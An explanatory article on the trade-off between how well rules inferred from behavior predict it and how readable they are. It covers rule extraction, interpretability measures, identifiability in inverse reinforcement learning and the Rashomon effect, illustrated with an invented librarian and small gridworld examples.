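# Accuracy versus readability when inferring rules from observed behavior

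## What does it mean to extract a rule from behavior, and how are fit and legibility measured?

Extracting a rule from behavior means observing what a person, an animal or a machine does and writing a general statement that accounts for it. A psychologist who models how people play a game does this, as does an engineer who replaces a neural network (a model with too many adjustable numbers for anyone to read directly) with a short list of conditions. The rule can be judged by how closely it predicts the behavior and by how easily a person can read, check and follow it. Rules that do well on one of these measures often do less well on the other. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (2025) describes neuroscientists as usually having to choose between interpretable models of animal behavior and models that predict it better but are often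 hard to interpret.

The observer's evidence varies. It may be a log of choices, such as the 129,087 moves that 411 people made in repeated rock-paper-scissors, which Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. It may be a set of demonstrations, as when someone guides a robot arm through a task several times. An observer studying a neural network can also query it for thousands more answers, which is rarely possible with people. TREPAN, an early algorithm that Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queries a network to build a decision tree (a branching series of simple questions) that approximates what the network computes.

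### A librarian and three summaries

This example and its figures are invented. A librarian decides whether to grant requests to waive late fees. An observer has a long record of her decisions, with the facts of each request, and writes three summaries.

Rule B waives a first offense and charges for any later one. It is wrong on 10% of fresh decisions. Rule C adds three exceptions: it charges for a first offense if another reader was waiting for the book, and waives a later one if the borrower was in hospital or if the library never sent a reminder. It is wrong 6% of the time. Model A, a statistical model with hundreds of fitted weights, is wrong 4% of the time. Its two-point lead over Rule C comes entirely from accounting for the time of day, since in the last half hour before closing the librarian refuses requests that she would grant in the morning.

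All three are policies, that is, mappings from situations to actions or to probabilities of actions. The observer could have chosen another form.

| Form | What it contains | The librarian's practice in that form (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | An action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation | First offense: waive. Later offense: charge. |
| Reward function | A score for situations and actions, which the agent supposedly tries to maximize over time | Points for keeping a borrower's goodwill, minus points for teaching people that lateness is free |
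| Logical formula | A condition that every case must satisfy | For all requests, first offense implies waiver |
| Program | Code that computes the decision | `if earlier_offenses == 0: waive()` |
| Written principles | Sentences in ordinary language for someone to apply | "Everyone gets one free mistake." |

The reward function is the least direct of these, because it yields a decision only when combined with an assumption about how the agent pursues the score. Inferring a reward function from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A logical formula usually serves as a specification, an explicit statement of what an agent must or must not do. It may leave many cases open, and the one in the table leaves second offenses open. Programs can be as simple as the line above or can keep a memory of past rounds. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental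 diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026), a language model wrote short Python functions to represent the strategies of pairs of people who chose spots in a parking lot. It worked from the pairs' moves and the chat messages in which they had agreed on what to do.

### Fit, fidelity and accuracy

Fit is how well a rule or model predicts the observed behavior on cases that weren't used to build it. A rule that lists every past decision by date and borrower reproduces the librarian's record perfectly but can't predict new decisions. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) found a similar problem when language models tried to reconstruct code from examples of its inputs and outputs. The models often wrote longer and longer programs that scored perfectly on the visible examples but failed on new ones. Programs whose structure stayed stable from stage to stage succeeded 83.8% of the time, while those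 that only grew more complex did worst.

The simplest measure of fit is the share of new decisions that the rule predicts correctly, which is 94% for Rule C. If a model gives probabilities, a finer measure is the likelihood, the probability that the model assigned to what the person then did. Suppose one model gives a waiver a probability of 0.55, another gives it 0.95, and the librarian waives the fee. Both predictions are correct, but the second model has the higher likelihood. Wang and colleagues cross-validated this measure by fitting each model on one part of the data, scoring it on the other, then swapping the parts. They also normalized the score so that guessing evenly among rock, paper and scissors earns one third.

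Research on neural networks uses two related terms, fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity is the share of cases in which an extracted rule agrees with the network it came from. Accuracy is the share in which the rule gives the correct answer, regardless of what the network or person would have answered. According to *Understanding the data*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle listed the two separately in their 1995 survey of rule extraction, alongside comprehensibility. A simplified rule may classify well without reproducing the original model, as *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) found for rules about financial decisions. In the librarian's case, her record is enough to measure fit, but measuring accuracy requires an outside standard, such as a written fee policy.

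How much fit a readable rule costs is an empirical matter, and the price can be very uneven. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, predicted household income from the answers to a 2022 American survey. A combination of 500 decision trees, which would take 32,000 rules to write out, explained 55% of the variation in income on data held back from the fitting. Ten rules extracted from it explained 50%. A single small tree, equivalent to four rules, explained 28%. Getting rid of more than 31,000 rules therefore cost five points, and the step from ten rules to the small tree cost another 22. (The comparison is not a perfectly clean one, because the small tree was a separate model and not a cut-down version of the ten rules.)

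Such a choice can be laid out with a Pareto frontier, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is better on one goal without being worse on another. If shorter counts as more readable, Model A, Rule C and Rule B are all on the frontier. A rule with ten exceptions and a 7% error rate would not be, because Rule C is shorter and matches the librarian's decisions more often.

The frontier can contain several programs, so choosing one requires a further rule. Wang and colleagues chose the simplest program φ on the frontier whose likelihood ℓ(φ) on evaluation data was within a small margin ε of the best, that is, ℓ(φ) > max ℓ − ε. They set ε to 0.005. The same method works for the librarian if the share of correct predictions replaces likelihood. A margin of one percentage point selects Model A, three points selects Rule C, and seven points selects Rule B. Someone has to choose the margin,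 because it can't be derived from the record of decisions.

### Legible to whom, and for what?

Legibility has no formula as settled as likelihood. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, which leaves open what counts as understandable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the term covers several distinct ideas, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it ill-defined. It helps to define legibility, or readability, for a particular reader, as how well that reader can understand a rule, predict its verdicts and spot its errors.

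How legible a rule is depends on the reader's time, expertise and access to information. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a decision at a hospital bedside allows seconds or minutes, while a scientific question may allow days. They also expect that a specialist may prefer a larger model that confirms known facts over a smaller, more opaque one. In the library, the same rule is read by a substitute with a queue at her desk, a borrower who wants to contest a refusal and a city auditor looking for favoritism. The exception for books that another reader was waiting for is easy for the substitute to check because she can see the list of holds, but the borrower cannot see the list and so cannot check that part of the rule.

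Legibility depends on the task as much as on the reader. One task is simulation, which in Lipton's strict version means that a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently legible, since a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that a tree can be much larger than the path one case takes through it, so a rule can be easy to apply to a single request but too large to understand as a whole.

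*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes two tests of simulation. In forward simulation, the reader gets a case and an explanation and predicts the verdict. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees a case with its verdict and predicts what would happen if some detail changed. For example, if Rule C charged a borrower for a second offense, the reader might predict the verdict had the reminder never gone out. Finding errors is a different task, since the reader has to notice that the rule's verdict is wrong for the case. Applying the rule is also different, because someone at the desk has to establish facts that a test would supply, such as whether the borrower really was in hospital.

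Direct tests show that people can have one of these abilities and lack another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. In the first experiment, the model had either two or eight inputs, and its workings were either visible or hidden. Every group saw the same predictions for the apartments used to compare the groups.

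People who could see the workings of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model with its workings hidden, even though everyone would have done better on average by simply following the model. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was much too high. Surprisingly, participants who could see the workings corrected this mistake less than those who could not. In a later experiment, a note flagged the odd apartments and the difference essentially disappeared, which suggests that the visible numbers had distracted people from what was unusual about the apartment. A single legibility score would have hidden these differences between how well people predicted the model, how closely they followed it and how much they corrected its mistakes.

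People can also predict a system's behavior without being able to state its rule. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves, using highlighted regions meant to show what the classification depended on. When the highlighting was fully correct, participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 14 of the 51 people in that group could name the feature that separated the classes, and across the study some participants predicted accurately while describing the wrong pattern. More accurate highlighting did not always improve predictions. Participants did no meaningfully better when 70% of the highlighting was in the right place than when 55% was, and both groups stayed near chance. The study tested highlighted regions rather than written rules, so its results apply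 to rules only by analogy, but they are a reason to ask readers both to predict the system's behavior and to state its rule.

Such experiments take time and money, so researchers more often use proxies that a computer can calculate from the rule itself. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists the usual ones for sets of rules, including the number of rules, the length of the longest rule, the number of attributes the rules mention and the overlap between rules. For programs, Wang and colleagues used Halstead effort, which estimates how hard a program is to understand based on counts of its operators and variables.

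Counts of rules and condition checks are precise proxies for legibility, but they can leave out parts of a system that are hard to understand. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) compares two systems that play the video game Seaquest. One uses 16 rules and an average of 23.56 condition checks per decision, while the other uses 4 rules and 3 checks. But those 4 rules only choose among skills, and the skills are neural networks that the counts don't include, so a reader could follow every rule and still not know how the submarine will move.

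Length also does not capture everything people want from a rule. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) asked people which of two rules was more plausible. Shorter rules had no advantage on any of the four datasets, and on two of them people preferred the longer rules. This is evidence against treating length as a general measure of how people judge rules, but it does not show that long rules are easy to follow, because a rule can be plausible without being easy to use. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, 36 respondents found simplified rules easier, but the form they preferred in practice varied with their profession.

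Doshi-Velez and Kim advise relying on a proxy once tests with people have validated it for the kind of model in question. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) takes roughly this approach. It surveyed people on what various formulas would output and measured simulatability by the rate of correct answers. By that standard, we can tell from the texts alone that Rule B is shorter than Rule C, but the claim that Rule B is more legible to the substitute at the desk is a prediction that testing the substitute could refute.

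### Does the closing-time strictness belong to the rule?

Model A correctly represents the librarian as stricter near closing. Whether a rule extracted from her behavior should include this depends on the rule's purpose, and the example so far has not distinguished between three purposes.

Someone may simply want to predict her decisions. A borrower who hopes for a waiver should come in the morning, so a model for that purpose should include the time of day, and fit is the right measure of it. But a pattern that holds in the record can fail once people act on it. Lipton gives the example of a model trained to predict death from pneumonia, which rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true.

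Someone else may want to know what produces the librarian's decisions. She may be tired by then, she may have to count the till and have no time to look up a borrower's history, or the people who come in late may differ from the morning's borrowers in ways that the record omits. Each explanation could produce the same refusals, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if the library hired an evening assistant. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) note that behavior alone typically doesn't determine the underlying model, so they also use what people say while they work. Wang and colleagues treat their own programs as hypotheses about how players decide.

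For this aim, mistakes also need explaining. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) infers programs that reproduce wrong answers to puzzles. These programs are systematically simpler than the reference programs for the correct solutions, so an error can follow an orderly rule. Similarly, someone studying how the librarian thinks would want to explain her refusals at closing time even if she regretted every one.

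The remaining aim is to find the norm that the librarian means to follow, but a record of behavior can fit more than one norm. *Meaning and Rule-Following* sets out Saul Kripke's 1982 version of this old philosophical problem. Kripke imagined a function called "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their record fits "plus" and "quus" equally well. Knowing how the person is disposed to answer doesn't single out the rule they are trying to follow either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

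That last point applies to the library. The record contains plenty of closing-time requests, but two explanations can produce the same decisions. The librarian may follow the rule "waive a first offense, except in the last half hour", or she may follow "waive a first offense" and slip when she is tired. Some philosophers reply that a disposition can be present while something interferes with it, as salt remains soluble even when it fails to dissolve in water that is already saturated. Applying this to the librarian requires a way to tell interference from the rule itself, which is the same question of whether the clock is part of her rule.

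Legal philosophy suggests what other evidence to look for. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* explains how H.L.A. Hart distinguished social rules from habits. Both are regular patterns of behavior, but when a group has a rule, its members also treat the pattern as a common standard, criticize deviations and regard that criticism as legitimate. They need not think the rule is morally right; a judge may apply the law just to collect a salary. Hart was writing about groups, but acceptance as Shapiro describes it can also show in how people judge their own conduct, so the test extends fairly naturally to one person.

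Suppose a colleague tells the librarian that she refused a waiver at 5:45 after granting the same kind at ten. She might answer that nobody gets a waiver after half past five, because there is no time to check the borrower's history, and that the colleague should refuse too. In that case the strictness is part of the norm, and Rule C is missing a fourth exception. Or she might say that she should have let the borrower off. Then Model A's two-point lead comes from correctly predicting her lapses, and Rule C gives the answer she meant to give in those cases.

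## How many different rules explain the same behavior equally well?

The librarian's record could not show whether her refusals at closing time came from a norm or from fatigue, and a longer record would not have helped. This is a lack of identifiability, which means that even unlimited data of a given kind would not single out one answer. The problem is especially bad for reward functions because infinitely many of them fit any policy, even if the observer sees the whole policy and the agent never makes a mistake.

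Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave inverse reinforcement learning its present form in a 2000 paper. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to infer rewards both to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward that would make them succeed at a task. They also argued that a reward often describes behavior much more briefly than a policy does. A driver's policy has to cover every arrangement of cars on the road, while the reward might depend only on speed, comfort and collisions. If that is right, inferring a reward function is a promising way to find a readable rule.

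In the standard setting, an agent takes an action in each state, which leads to a next state with some probability, and the reward function assigns a reward to each step. The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The environment is everything in this setting except the reward. The observer usually knows the environment, sees the agent's policy and has to work out the reward.

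*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simple example of behavior with more than one explanation. An agent that moves from location A to location B may like B or dislike A.

### Constant rewards, changed units and missing experiments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, traced the ambiguity to several causes. One is the constant reward, which makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behavior. A librarian who cared about neither fees nor goodwill could still waive every first offense. Another is the choice of units, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call both representational unidentifiability. Experimental unidentifiability is their term for cases where the agent has never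 faced a situation in which two really different rewards would lead to different choices.

An observer can tolerate representational unidentifiability. A convention, such as assigning 0 to the worst state and 1 to the best, is enough to fix the units. Observed behavior can never rule out a constant reward, because an agent with nothing to gain may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a goal. Amin and Singh therefore require that a method find the right answer only when the true reward is not constant.

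Experimental unidentifiability is different, because more experiments can remove it. A theorem from Ng and Russell's paper shows how. Write P_a for the table of next-state probabilities when the agent takes action a, P_π for the same table under the observed policy, I for the identity matrix and R for the list of rewards, one per state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

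The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state. The condition therefore means that switching to action a for one step never leads, on average, to better states. Each observed policy confines R to a region with flat sides. Watching the same agent in another environment confines R to another region, and only the rewards in the overlap survive. (R = 0 satisfies every such inequality, which is the constant reward again.)

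Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can set the next-state probabilities freely needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward, apart from its units. If the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time comes close to the best possible result. Both results require an experimenter who can change the environment, so they can apply to a mouse in a maze but not to drivers choosing roads in a city.

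These results assume that the reward depends only on the state. If it can also depend on the step the agent takes, a much larger family of rewards explains the same behavior equally well.

### A reward that seems to punish reaching the goal

In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a way of changing a reward function that never changes which policies are best. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential. Then replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ by action a with

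R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping changes an agent's reward by adding the discounted potential of the state it enters and subtracting the potential of the state it leaves.

An invented environment has two ordinary states, A and B, and a goal, G, that ends the episode. From A, the agent can stay or move to B. From B, it can stay, go back to A or enter G. The discount factor is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for entering G. B is then given a potential of 5, while A and G stay at 0.

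| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |

The two columns rank all policies identically, even though someone who read the shaped column as a list of likes and dislikes would conclude that the agent enjoys reaching B and wants to avoid the goal. Starting from A, the direct route to the goal earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 under the shaped one. Going to B and staying there forever earns 0 under both, as does going back and forth between A and B.

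The totals agree because the potentials cancel. Entering B adds 0.9 × 5 to the reward, and whatever the agent does next subtracts 5 one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.9 × 5. If the agent stays at B, the next addition and subtraction cancel in the same way. Only the potential of the starting state is left over, and no policy can change where the agent starts. The goal must have a potential of 0 because the agent never leaves it, so no later step would subtract the potential added on entering.

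The shaped column is therefore accurate but hard to read. To see that the agent will enter G, a reader has to add up the later penalties for staying at B or turning back, and notice that −4 is the least bad outcome.

### What can be learned from an agent's probabilities

An agent that always takes its best action reveals very little about its reward, because the observer never learns how much better that action was than the others. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent whose behavior is more informative. This agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for choosing randomly. The bonus is the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, multiplied by a weight λ. As a result, the agent takes every action some of the time and better actions more often.

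Let f(s, a) be the reward and T(s′|s, a) the probability of moving to s′. Let V(s) be the value of state s, meaning the most that the agent can expect to collect from there on, bonuses included. The probability that the agent chooses action a in state s is then

π(a|s) = exp{[f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a)V(s′) − V(s)] / λ},

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

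f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)V(s′).

The observer can estimate π and T from observed frequencies but cannot observe V. Cao and colleagues proved that any function v can take V's place. For each v, the formula gives exactly one reward, and an agent with that reward behaves as observed and has v as its value function.

The proof uses the gap g between the agent's true values under this reward and the chosen v. The equations imply that the largest value of g is at most γ times itself and the smallest is at least γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the largest value cannot be positive and the smallest cannot be negative, so g is zero everywhere.

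Counting parameters gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so it leaves n reward parameters undetermined, one per state. Two rewards that fit the same policy differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

If v is zero everywhere, the reward is just λ log π(a|s). Suppose that the librarian waives 90% of first offenses and that λ is 1. Waiving then scores −0.105 and charging scores −2.303, and a librarian with this reward who never thought about the future would behave exactly as she does. The reward fits her behavior perfectly, but it only restates her policy on a logarithmic scale and is no easier to read. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent of this kind.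 Whether the reward is a shorter description than the policy, as Ng and Russell hoped, therefore depends on which of the tied rewards the observer picks.

Economists studying how people make sequences of choices reached much the same result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 as well as to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states to much more general sets, including continuous ones. It also states explicitly that the observer can change the reward freely for situations that never arise.

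### When a second agent settles the question

The value function combines the agent's immediate reward with the reward it expects later. An observer can separate the two by watching another agent that has the same reward function but weighs future rewards differently.

Suppose an agent can take an amount x today or wait and take y tomorrow. Waiting pays nothing, nothing happens afterwards, and λ is 1. The log odds that the agent takes the money today are then x − γy, where γ is its discount factor. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the money today 31% of the time, x − 0.9y is about −0.8. That fits x = 1 and y = 2, but it also fits x = 10 and y = 12. If another agent with a discount factor of 0.5 faces the same choice and is equally likely to take the money today or wait, then x − 0.5y = 0, and only x = 1 and y = 2 fit both agents.

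Cao and colleagues proved a general version. Two agents share a reward, but their discount factors or next-state probabilities differ. Their behavior determines the reward up to an added constant if the two decision problems are "value-distinguishing". To state the condition, write γ̃ and T̃ for the second agent's discount factor and probabilities. Whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a)w̃(s′)

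for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant. The left side is a change to the reward that the first agent's behavior cannot reveal, and the right side is a change that the second agent's behavior cannot reveal. The condition rules out any change, other than an added constant, that would escape notice in both.

Observing two agents with different discount factors does not always determine the rewards. In the example, suppose waiting gives an unknown reward z. The log odds become x − z − γy, so we can infer y and x − z from the two agents' behavior, but not x and z separately. Observing more agents with other discount factors would not separate them.

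*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into one that a computer can check. The method places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side for each action, then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of independent columns and n is the number of states. If the agents differ only in their discount factors, a separate condition requires the actions to lead to sufficiently varied next states. The example with unknown z fails this test because the agent has only one real choice to make.

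Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. But real environments often contain a variable that random ones lack, one that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues proved that in such an environment no number of agents is enough to identify the reward. For example, a farmer may love rainy days, but we can't learn this from her choices because none of them affects the rain.

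They then tried a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. The matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and investment), the behavior determined it exactly. This restriction made the reward easier to read as well as identifiable. But the result depends on the assumption, which was true here because they had built the firm that way.

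Cao and colleagues show that observing a single agent can be enough to infer the reward if the reward depends only on the state, or if it stays the same over a fixed number of steps and the observer knows the final payoff. Both cases also require the environment to be varied enough. Even then, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the equations are nearly redundant.

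### Which ties matter depends on the use

An observer who only wants to predict an agent in familiar conditions can use any of the tied rewards, but one who wants to know what the agent cares about needs the true one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which ambiguities affect which uses of an inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate analyze a second kind of change to the reward that doesn't affect behavior. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 5 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 10 for X and 0 for Y, so an agent that maximizes its average reward behaves the same way under both. They call this S′-redistribution. They proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way in an environment exactly when they differ by some combination of potential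 shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

For the entropy-regularized agent, the observed policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for another common model, in which the agent makes better choices more often but does not plan for its own randomness. Every reward that fits either agent therefore ranks policies correctly, as long as the environment stays the same. An agent that always takes the best action reveals less, because its behavior shows which route it prefers but usually not how much worse the next-best route would be.

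The guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. In the example with X and Y, suppose the action now leads to X nine times out of ten. One reward still averages 5, but the other averages 9. Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in the next-state probabilities, however small, some pair of rewards that fit the old behavior equally well will be as far apart as their distance measure allows. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

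With the shaped reward in the table above, a small change in the discount factor can change the agent's behavior. Suppose a new agent has that reward but a discount factor of 0.87 instead of 0.9. Entering the goal from B still gives a reward of −4, but staying at B forever now gives a total discounted reward of −0.5 / (1 − 0.87), or about −3.85. The new agent will therefore walk to B and stay there, whereas under the original reward it would have gone to the goal.

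These worst-case results prove that some reward compatible with the behavior would mislead the engineer, but they don't show how often a particular method would pick it. Rolland and colleagues found cases in which transfer works even though identification fails. In a grid where wind pushes the agent around, observing four agents under different winds did not determine the reward, but it was enough to train an optimal agent for a new wind, because every reward that fit the four agents had the same optimal behavior there.

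In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) ask how much ambiguity matters, rather than whether it does. They criticize most existing methods for picking an arbitrary reward from those compatible with the behavior and treating it as the true one. Their alternative starts with the intended use and a way to measure loss for it. It finds the largest loss each possible decision could incur under any compatible reward, then chooses the decision for which that loss is smallest. The size of that loss shows whether the evidence is good enough for the intended use. If the aim is to report a single reward, the safest choice may not fit the behavior at all. For example, when only two very different rewards are possible, reporting a point halfway between them limits the largest possible error, even if that point explains nothing the agent did.

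Other recent work also either stops short of recovering the exact reward or uses more evidence. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another, and looks for a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses as the true one. Observing a single fixed pair of strategies can be insufficient to find even such a reward. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to infer the rewards behind language models' behavior and uses failures as constraints to rule out some candidates, whereas earlier methods gave every comparison the same weight.

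All of this assumes the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into choices. People make mistakes of unknown kinds, which adds more ambiguity.

### Choosing the readable reward

Ties also have an advantage. If many rewards fit equally well, an observer can choose the most readable one without losing any fit. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, turned this idea into a procedure. It starts with a reward function r that some learning method has produced, possibly in the form of a neural network that nobody can read. It also needs a cost J that is high for rewards that are hard to read. The procedure then looks for

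r′ = the reward with the lowest J among all rewards equivalent to r.

Jenner and Gleave treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping, so the computer only has to adjust the potential of each state little by little until the cost stops falling. One of their costs is the average size of the reward, which favors rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favors smooth rewards. They acknowledge that no simple formula covers everything that makes a reward readable, and suggest trying several costs and showing the user all the results.

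Jenner and Gleave first tested the procedure on ten-by-ten gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares. In one, the true reward was 1 on a goal square and 0 elsewhere. In another, it favored a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised these rewards with various potentials, including random ones that made the pattern impossible to see. The procedure reliably recovered something close to the original rewards.

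The procedure did much worse on rewards that a computer had learned. Jenner and Gleave tested it on rewards learned from demonstrations and on rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviors. In the gridworlds, the rewards learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after processing, though the goal was sometimes a little easier to see. The rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true rewards. The procedure helped more in mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. There it made rewards learned from comparisons much simpler, but some noise remained.

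Jenner and Gleave suspect that the remaining noise is real error in the learned rewards. When they disguised the true mountain car reward and processed it, the procedure removed the disguise and produced a simple reward without noise. If they are right, the learned rewards were partly wrong, not just complicated versions of a simple reward, and potential shaping can't correct mistakes. Noise that remains after processing can therefore be a sign that the learned reward is wrong. The evidence consists of plots, though, not tests in which people used the rewards to predict behavior or find errors.

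The simpler the reward this procedure finds, the greater the risk that a reader takes it for a discovery about the agent, when it partly reflects the choice of J. For example, in the small environment with A, B and G, the sizes of the rewards for the five possible steps add up to 1 for the original reward and 14 for the shaped reward in the table. A J based on size therefore correctly ranks the original as simpler. But potentials of 0.9 at A and 1 at B give a smaller total than either. Both steps on the direct route to the goal then have a reward of 0, while staying at A gives −0.09, staying at B gives −0.1 and going back to A gives −0.19. The sizes add up to 0.38, the lowest total that potential shaping can reach here.

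This reward is easy to read, but it describes an agent that dislikes wasting time, while the original describes one that wants a prize at the goal. A complexity measure that counted the steps with a nonzero reward would favor the prize, which needs one such step instead of three. No behavior in this environment could show which description is true. An honest report would present both, or at least say that the choice between them came from the complexity measure and not from the agent.

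Limited data leaves even more rules that fit the observed behavior. Shehab and colleagues studied agents whose rewards change over time, and designed an algorithm that finds the rewards that explain the behavior with the fewest changes. It works backward from the last step, keeping the same reward for as long as a single reward can explain the behavior. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes in each of ten test cases. When it had to estimate the policy from 200,000 recorded runs, it found an average of 1.1 of the five changes. It needed eight million runs to find all five every time.

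Choosing the simplest explanation that the evidence allows is reasonable, but a reader who concluded from it that the agent's goals had changed once would be badly mistaken.

A preference for simplicity can also improve predictions. In another experiment, Shehab and colleagues looked for a reward with as few features as possible, and the result predicted behavior in altered gridworlds better than two older methods did. However, the true reward had only two features, so the preference for simplicity suited this case.

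### When the readable rule is only almost as good

Most readable rules come close to the best model's accuracy but don't match it exactly. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman called such near ties between different models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In his example, an analyst can choose 5 out of 30 variables in about 140,000 ways, and many of the resulting models may have almost the same error. Each would lead the analyst to a different conclusion about which variables matter.

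A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose error is within a small margin ε of the best model's error. Wang and colleagues chose from a set of this kind when they picked the simplest program whose likelihood was close to the best.

Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complex models. Cynthia Rudin argued against this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She claimed that the trade-off is often absent when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized features. In such cases, so many models are about equally accurate that it would be surprising if none of them were readable.

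One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-condition rule based on age, sex and number of past offenses was about as accurate as COMPAS.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) examines when a class of simple models is likely to contain one that is nearly as accurate as the best model in a larger class. One version of the argument treats the simple models as a random sample from the larger class. If a fraction ρ of the larger class is in the Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best, then the chance that none of N randomly chosen models is in the set is about (1 − ρ)^N. With ρ at 1% and N at 300, that chance is about 5%, so at least one simple model is very likely to be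 nearly as accurate as the best.

Another version does not need the random sample. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that the Rashomon set is large enough to contain some model and all its close neighbors. The set must therefore contain a simple model.

The fraction ρ is usually hard to measure. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several learning algorithms on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, a simpler model is worth looking for. Similar performance suggests but doesn't guarantee that one exists, because algorithms can also perform alike when the Rashomon set is small.

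The existence of many good models does not guarantee that one of them is readable, because short rules are not a random sample of all possible rules. For example, no short list of conditions on individual pixels will recognize a cat, even though many neural networks can. For images, Rudin built networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, which makes the reasoning easier to follow but does not produce a rule that someone could write down. Even when a good short rule exists, finding it can take an impractical amount of computation.

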